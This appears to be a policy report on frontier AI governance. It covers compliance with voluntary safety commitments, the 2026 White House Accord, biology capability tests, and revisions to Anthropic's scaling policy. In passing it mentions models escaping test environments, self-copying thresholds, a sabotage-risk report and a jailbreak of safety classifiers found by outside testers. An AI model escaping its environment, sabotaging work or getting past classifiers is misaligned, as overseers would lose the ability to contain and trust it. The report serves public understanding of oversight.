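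Westover also argues against relying on a risk ceiling for now, although the August paper had called it the best system if governments could run it well. He writes that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve it. He compares a plan to stop later to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Habryka made a similar complaint in 2023, but Westover's applies to a rule that governments would enforce.

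### What this side predicted

Advocates of outside rules gave few dates, but their case depends on five predictions:

- **Company promises will fail under pressure.** Campos wrote that, given their record, he did not expect companies to adopt ambitious policies without government intervention. A company that kept a costly promise to stop while its rivals carried on would count against this.
- **Governments that copy company policies will copy weak ones.** Campos expected companies to argue that pausing was unrealistic, and legislators to miss the difference between a strict policy and a loose one. A law that took company thresholds and made them stricter would prove him wrong.
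- **Public and political support for slowing AI can grow large enough to act on.** The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) suggests that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Repeated serious incidents without any binding limit would count against this.
- **Governments can enforce a limit.** Inspectors can try out the methods beforehand, but the full test comes only when somebody has a strong reason to cheat.
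- **China will accept a verified deal.** A refusal of a serious American offer would count against this.

Observers can test the first prediction against companies' conduct, but nobody can fully test the last two until governments try. People who favour a treaty have therefore had fewer chances to be proved wrong than people who trusted company promises.

### Could anyone enforce it?

In November 2026, Amodei repeated his view that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". One difficulty is that a company could evade almost any limit by doing forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He therefore wants audited accounts of all computing power first. Auditors would also have to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, which is hard because much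 research does both. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of research done under the safety quota. If a company used the quota to improve its models, its rivals could then copy the improvements.

Countries could undermine a deal to limit AI by hiding chips. Plan A assumes that China would secretly keep the 1.5 percent of its AI chips that could not be traced, which would be 30,000 chips if it owned two million. It calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But that estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that no such deal could work once people can train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware.

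A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has done with military radar. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if both governments secretly held a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but its authors accept that it cannot do so indefinitely.

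### Would China win?

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States leads by about four to eight months, and that the effective lead is longer because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and that American companies could speed up again before then. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

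Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases his argument on chips instead. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and he expects this advantage to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* questions whether China is racing in the way American officials assume.

These replies make a short American slowdown look tolerable. They give much less support to a slowdown of ten years or more, which would need China's agreement. Plan A suggests China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and because an enforced tie is better than losing. But the same reasoning gives the United States a motive to refuse, since the side that is ahead gives up more by accepting a tie.

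### What would the time be for?

Evan Hubinger complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that pause advocates had no coherent policy position. MIRI and the AI Futures Project now have coherent positions, but they disagree about what should happen during the delay. MIRI would continue the halt until researchers know how to proceed safely. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would use AI systems at the level of top human experts to do most of that research, which partly answers Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need strong models. However, people would have to keep those systems under control before knowing how to align them.

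Some readers of *AI 2040* preferred a delay of more than 25 years, and one wanted to use it to raise human intelligence so that wiser people could make the decision. The plan's author doubted that such enhancement could reach most of the population in under 30 years, and noted that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

Waiting also has downsides. The think tank IFP lists slower economic growth and later cures for disease, and would slow AI only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Astral Codex Ten adds that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible in the meantime, and that a long agreement may collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. If an AI treaty collapsed after unused chips had piled up for years, developers could advance very quickly. Because of this danger, the AI Futures Project proposes that each side be able to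 destroy the other's chips if the deal breaks down.

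## Did companies keep their voluntary promises?

Conditional commitments depend on public promises binding companies before any law does. Critics such as Campos expected such promises to fail under pressure. Governments have collected three sets of promises that help test this: at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. For the first two sets, public evidence shows that companies did a little over half of what they promised. They were most reliable about describing their products and joining safety bodies. Showing that their models were secure against theft was among the promises they kept least reliably.

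### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed eight White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House set up no system for checking compliance, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring a commitment.

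In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original document. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and did not use leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

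One indicator came from the commitment to protect model weights, which includes a "robust insider threat detection program", a way to notice employees trying to steal a model. A company earned the point if its own documents showed that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme among the security measures for ASL-2. Amazon earned a point on a neighbouring indicator for describing how it secures model weights, but scored zero on this one because Wang and colleagues found nothing about insider threats specific to its Nova models.

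The average score across all companies was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for securing model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on this measure. Wang and colleagues report these averages inconsistently, also giving 53 and 54 percent overall and 23 percent for weight security. Most of the discrepancy comes from Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

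The averages hide very large differences between individual promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum that develops safety standards | 16 |
| State which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Publish tests for severe dangers | 5 |
| Publish the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Set up a bounty or contest for finding flaws | 4 |
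| Red-team for every listed type of risk | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

### What public evidence can miss

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept the promise. The company may have kept it without publishing any evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Amazon, for example, may well watch for insider threats and prefer not to describe how. Adobe disclosed that it red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but not which risks it looks for, so it got no credit for internal red-teaming.

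This problem is worst for security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that each security measure they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but it does not show what the companies that disclosed less were doing. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

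The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made audio and images, their best result by far. But eight of the fourteen companies with full marks received them by default because they made no audio or image models. Anthropic was one of the eight, and excluding this four-point category would lower its overall score from 80 percent to 77 percent (20 out of 26). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeats the finding that companies did best on such measures without mentioning the default scores. The eight companies that did make audio or image models still averaged 84 percent, so the finding remains reasonably sound.

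A yes-or-no score also gives the same credit for a token effort as for a thorough one. Every company earned the point for joining a safety forum because all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, regardless of what they did there. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, but the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

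Later evidence on information sharing has the same weakness. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 it reported that members had successfully done so. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Forum did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident they had covered. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the companies fully kept this promise.

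### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. They would assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not bring the risk back below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". METR had proposed this kind of conditional commitment eight months earlier. Each company was to publish a framework setting this out before the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. A few days before that deadline, the UK government added more companies to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty.

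Many companies left the work late. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025. More than half of them announced their frameworks that year, over seven months after the promise, so they either finished in the last six weeks before the deadline or missed it. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the Seoul promises, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. This is a stricter test than counting frameworks, because a company could publish one and still leave out something it had promised to include.

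*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists the twelve companies that had published frameworks by late 2025, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. It also names six that had signed but not published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed but are on neither list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight non-publishers, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

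The leading American companies have a better record. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI now have frameworks, which partly supports the prediction that rivals would follow Anthropic. But these companies had also made promises to two governments, so competition over safety may not have been the main cause. Many of the frameworks are also weak on the specifics that the prediction included.

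### How much the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have improved a great deal by adopting what others had already written.

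These low scores do not mean that companies broke the Seoul promise. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational, and companies had never agreed to manage AI like a nuclear plant. Campos, one of the researchers, led the paper that the standard comes from, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta finished slightly above Google DeepMind here because its written commitments were more explicit, but assessments that also count research and published test results put Google DeepMind well ahead.

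The findings about wording matter more for the Seoul promise. The signatories had agreed to define intolerable risk, but all twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe", with no way to measure whether a model had reached them. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting, or would act "as appropriate", and a company that has only said it may consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its commitment.

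In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a broken promise, because xAI had committed in its framework to share such results. They also report that an early draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. Even if the draft was not binding, under the Seoul commitments xAI should have had a finished framework by February, five months before it released Grok 4. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

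Similar reporting gaps were common before Grok 4. Only five of the sixteen White House signatories had published tests for severe dangers by the end of 2024. Amazon disclosed that people inside and outside the company had red-teamed its models, but not what they found.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of the companies had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. This is hard to reconcile with their promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. That promise makes no exception for cases where rivals' models are just as dangerous. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them until none of its models crosses them, which makes it hard for outsiders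 to accuse it of breaking its promise.

The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and so is not neutral, but seven outside experts assigned the grades. They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The previous edition covered eight companies, and Cumming (2025) summed up its findings in the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Four of those eight companies have since received lower grades, and only Meta has received a higher one. The grades are only indirect evidence of whether companies kept their promises, because they cover safety in general and include companies, such as DeepSeek, that never signed the Seoul commitments.

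The reviewers also noticed that five American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. If the companies made those improvements because of the coming legal requirements, the improvements are not evidence that voluntary promises work without law.

### Were the kept promises the cheap ones?

The data only partly support the idea that companies keep promises that are easy to fulfill, visible or already part of their plans.

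Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a promise that a company carries out in public will score higher than one it keeps equally well in private. Comparing promises that should be equally visible avoids this problem. All sixteen companies described what their models could do and fifteen stated inappropriate uses, but only five published tests for severe dangers, although all of this could appear in the same report. A list of capabilities helps a company sell its model, while tests for severe dangers cost more to run and can produce embarrassing results.

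Cost alone does not explain the results, however. A large company can easily afford to reward people who find flaws in its models, and has good reason to publicise the offer. Yet companies averaged only 34 percent on this commitment, which surprised the researchers. Educating the public is also cheap and visible, but no company earned the point for it. The researchers applied a strict standard here, deciding that Anthropic had not improved citizens' understanding of AI by inviting about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system.

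Commercial advantage seems to explain the pattern better than low cost does. Descriptions of capabilities serve as advertising, while a bounty invites strangers to look for faults. But explanations like this are easy to find once the scores are known, so this one would need to be tested on promises that nobody has scored yet.

It is even harder to tell whether companies had planned to do these things anyway, because the study did not record what each company was doing before it signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, although both had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fit the first group's existing practices better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for other companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since membership itself could earn two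 of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points. The rest could be because the companies that joined were already working on safety.

The Seoul commitments provide the clearest evidence of how cost affects whether companies keep their promises. A company can write a framework with a few months of staff time, and twelve of the twenty signatories did. A company that stops work on a model could lose a product and its place in the market, and four of the most important signatories have loosened their pledges to stop. The White House indicators include nothing as expensive as Anthropic's commitment to pause or OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research, so the 52 percent average probably overstates how dependable voluntary promises are when a lot of money is at stake.

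### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of one page plus signatures. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

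1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
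4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about breaking into other systems came after three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had disclosed cases of models getting beyond their test environments. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

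For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Neither Basu nor Mascellino mentions a deadline, a penalty or a duty to publish the audits. The White House commitments of 2023 had no penalties or system of verification either, and Wang and colleagues identified the lack of verification as the commitments' main design flaw.

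The outside audit could supply some of that verification, depending on who conducts it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules about who may conduct audits. But Karpf, who has no such interest, had raised a similar concern about evaluators' independence.

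Several signatories would have to change their practices to keep the accord, so it will be a better test than a promise to describe a model's capabilities. Stelling and colleagues had scored all six signatories on governance, which includes internal audit, outside audit and board oversight. Anthropic received 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Nvidia 23, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. Seven of the twelve frameworks in the study scored zero on internal audit.

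In early December 2026, the accord was just over two months old. An auditor can judge controls only after they have operated for a while, so even a fully compliant company might have had nothing to publish yet. Google DeepMind and Meta will be the most informative cases. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged both to set up audits of their safety frameworks. Outsiders will be able to see whether either company names an auditor, but they won't know how much the auditor is allowed to examine unless the company publishes the terms.

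## Did capability tests lead to pauses?

Under a conditional commitment, a company whose model proves dangerous should pause until its safeguards are ready. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got test results that they could not dismiss. They mostly responded by adding safeguards or limiting who could use a model, and kept training new models. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

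### What the biology rule required

By then Anthropic had rewritten its 2023 policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-3. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The model's help is compared with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year.

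Anthropic promised that if it could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it would "act as though" the model had crossed it. It would then apply ASL-3 protections and check whether the model needed even stronger ones.

If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the model's weights on an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any new model that became as capable as the first until ASL-3 security was in place. The policy let Anthropic continue training while it was still working on protections against misuse, so only a gap in security could stop training. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw or delete anything.

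### Tests that could not settle the question

Most of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" tests. A low score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score only means that the test can no longer rule the ability out. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already beaten the human experts' average of 22.1 percent on one set of virology questions, and Anthropic had still judged it safe to release under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

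According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in the laboratory. A model can do well on such questions and still be of little use to a would-be attacker, who also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

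Anthropic's more elaborate tests of Opus 4 gave conflicting results, which Anthropic published in the model's system card:

| Test | Bar | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model | Improvement of up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| The model carries out two long virology tasks | Below 50 percent rules out danger; above 80 percent indicates it | 83 and 72 percent, with five attempts |
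| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1 percent | Above the bar, like earlier models |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| The model designs DNA that works and gets past the checks of companies that make it | Success with at least one dangerous agent | No design achieved both |

The planning trial was the closest to what the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write their plans, and the consultancy Deloitte graded them. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while people who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63 percent. The resulting ratio of about 2.5 was within Anthropic's acceptable range, but with groups this small the result could easily have been different. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent, the ratio would have been about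 2.86, just above that range. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to the threshold of 2.8 to rule out danger, which was a cautious reading of a result below the threshold. It was less strict about the virology task on which Opus 4 scored 83 percent, above the level meant to indicate danger. Anthropic wrote only that this result increased its concern. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 50 and 80 percent on both virology tasks and produced an improvement of 1.70 times in the planning trial. Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

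### A laboratory trial that finished too late

A more direct test is to give novices harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The research group Active Site did this between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

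*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 percent of the group with AI (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it (about five people). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, but neither this trend nor the difference in completion rates was statistically significant. On written biology problems, by contrast, novices with models of that generation scored far higher than novices without them, and sometimes higher than experts.

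The trial began after Anthropic had released Opus 4, so it could not inform the decision to release it. The trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices little help in the laboratory, but by the time the results were public in February 2026, Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. The results provided little evidence about a model several versions newer. Even an earlier trial might not have been conclusive, because participants had eight weeks, while the threshold allows an attacker up to a year.

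### What ASL-3 added

Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it knew how Opus 4 would score. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to do this after releasing Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. When it released Opus 4, it still had not determined whether the model required ASL-3, and it said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

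Anthropic called this decision proactive. The preparations were proactive, but the company's own policy required ASL-3 once its tests had failed to rule out danger. The rule worked as intended here, since an ambiguous result led to stronger safeguards.

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences on many questions. Anthropic also searched past conversations for misuse, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

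Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a model's files take up a terabyte and the limit is ten gigabytes an hour, a thief needs about four days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice.

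Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, mentions no delay to training or release. The new safeguards moderately increased computing and blocked some questions from legitimate users. Outside testers later found a general way around the biology filters in roughly 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the problem after they reported it. The 2023 policy had required a model to withstand "many dozens of hours" of expert attacks on each subject, but the 2025 version specified no number of hours.

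### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied that level in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution. It had warned a month earlier that its coming models might reach the level. It launched ChatGPT agent with the extra safeguards in place. OpenAI had released o3 that April without a High rating, despite the model's results against virologists.

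Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its danger levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025. The company tested more often and sped up work on safeguards, but kept the model on sale. In August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It said it needed more tests to find out whether the model had reached the danger level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

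Both companies postponed a release to make time for testing. Google DeepMind showed Deep Think in May but gave it only to selected testers at first, saying it wanted to do more safety evaluations. OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights in July because it could not recall the weights after publishing them. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology, concluded that even this version fell short of High, and released the model in August. Both companies released their models after seeing the test results, but neither delay shows what the company would have done if the results had been clearly bad and its safeguards had not been ready.

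### A restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems first. In its 2025 policy, the company had set no threshold for hacking, but had said it would consider phased releases and different levels of access for models with advanced skills in this area.

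Anthropic's April decision to withhold a model from most customers is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales because of what a model can do. The decision paused general release, but selected customers could still use the model and Anthropic could keep training its successors.

How well a restricted release substitutes for a pause depends on the danger. If the main worry is that criminals will misuse a model, keeping it away from them addresses most of the problem, unless someone steals it. Restriction helps much less if the worry is that the model will escape human control or speed up AI research too much, because the company still uses it.

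### Habryka's prediction market

In October 2023, Evan Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka doubted it and opened a prediction market on whether the company's security commitments as of October 28 would make it "pause scaling for at least one month" (*Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them …*).

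Habryka and Hubinger were to decide the answer together. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in turn, including Karnofsky and Christiano. He would wait to resolve the market until Anthropic reached ASL-4, unless it became clear earlier that the answer would not change. When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments, Habryka replied that stronger ones could still count towards a yes, but that he would resolve the market as no if the changes were not strictly stronger.

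Traders put the chance of a pause at about 35 percent in late 2023. Their estimate had fallen to 21 percent by February 2025 and 11 percent by that October. On 1 April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, put the chance at about zero in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, even though AI had advanced rapidly and Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

Only about thirty people traded, with play money, so the exact prices mean little. Their direction is more informative, because the question could fairly easily resolve yes. One trader complained that Anthropic could stop for a month or two, make a token effort on safety and resume, and the market would still count that as a pause. He put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5 percent. Traders might also not know about a pause that Anthropic kept secret, although Hubinger could presumably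 have reported one when the question was settled.

### Why the tests did not stop training

The most favourable explanation is that Anthropic had its safeguards ready in time. It had published plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 and stepped up its preparations after Sonnet 3.7, so it did not need to pause when Opus 4 came too close to the threshold. Supporters of RSPs had hoped that the threat of a pause would lead companies to prepare safeguards in time.

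This explanation fits the protections against misuse well, but it leaves the original premise untested, as in the case where no model from the imaginary company Alder reached the company's threshold. Anthropic could carry out the ASL-3 measures whenever it chose to pay for them, and it did, so nobody learned whether it would have paused if the measures had taken another six months.

Vague thresholds may also have played a part. Anthropic's policy put no number on how much help counts as "significantly" helping someone make a weapon. The company did set bars of 2.8 and 5 times for the planning trial, but it regarded a written plan as a weak stand-in for a real attack. It admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept its list of worrying abilities private. In October 2024 it had stopped using tests fixed in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was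 far enough from the threshold. Its justification, that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, was reasonable, but without such tests outsiders find it much harder to say that a model has crossed the threshold.

The next biology threshold, for help to state weapons programmes, had the same problem. One test for it asked about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms and had no pass mark. The test's designers expected human experts to score around 10 percent, and Opus 4 scored about 45 percent. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that Sonnet 3.7 had scored nearly as high. But it also warned that comparing each model only with the last could hide when a model crosses a threshold, so it gave the result little weight.

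In biology, vagueness made Anthropic more cautious because, under its policy, doubt was a reason to act. The effect was different for the threshold for automating a junior AI researcher's work. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered some of the same ground as the safety case that the policy required above the threshold. If Anthropic had decided that the model had crossed, the policy would have required that safety case and ASL-3 security, so a pause was unlikely either way.

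The remaining explanation is that Anthropic loosened its rules before they could cause trouble. Mowshowitz writes that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Anthropic made three revisions before releasing Opus 4, and they support this charge to different degrees.

The October 2024 revision made two large changes. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could do many of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive unaided would have triggered ASL-3. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It also narrowed the security standard. The original policy was supposed to make theft by states very expensive, but the new one excluded state hackers who specifically target Anthropic. Under Habryka's rule, the security change alone was probably enough to move his market towards no.

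The published scores don't show whether Opus 4 would have crossed the old self-copying threshold. The model solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult programming problems over ten runs, below the new checkpoint's bar of half. The 2023 rule used different tasks and gave credit for any task the model completed at least once in ten attempts, which would produce a higher score. The question had no practical effect in May 2025 because Anthropic switched on ASL-3 anyway.

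In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its general promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) accused the company of abandoning its pledge to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. The charge is only partly fair, because the same revision added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against that threshold before release. This was close to what the 2023 policy had promised for biology, so the change probably did not help Anthropic avoid a pause. But Anthropic had still not said what the ASL-4 safeguards would be, and it no longer had to define the tests for ASL-5 in advance.

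The amendment of 14 May 2025 is the most suspicious because it came eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. Until then, the security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

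Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable for a single amateur attacker, but a stolen model could spread to many people. Outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its own staff may also be less safe from outsiders. Anthropic did not say how many employees the exception covered.

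Anthropic loosened a safeguard just before the safeguard first applied, but this does not prove that the change let it avoid a pause. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures it did not want to keep, or discovered a gap at the last minute. Under the existing policy, it would have responded to a gap first with interim protections, and would have had to stop training only if another model in development was already as capable as Opus 4. To tell whether the amendment made a difference, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 required ASL-3 and what security it had in place that day.

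## Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025 loosened individual requirements but kept the commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, explained the decision at length. His account and the arguments that followed make this the clearest case of people revising their own safety strategy.

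### Three versions of the rule

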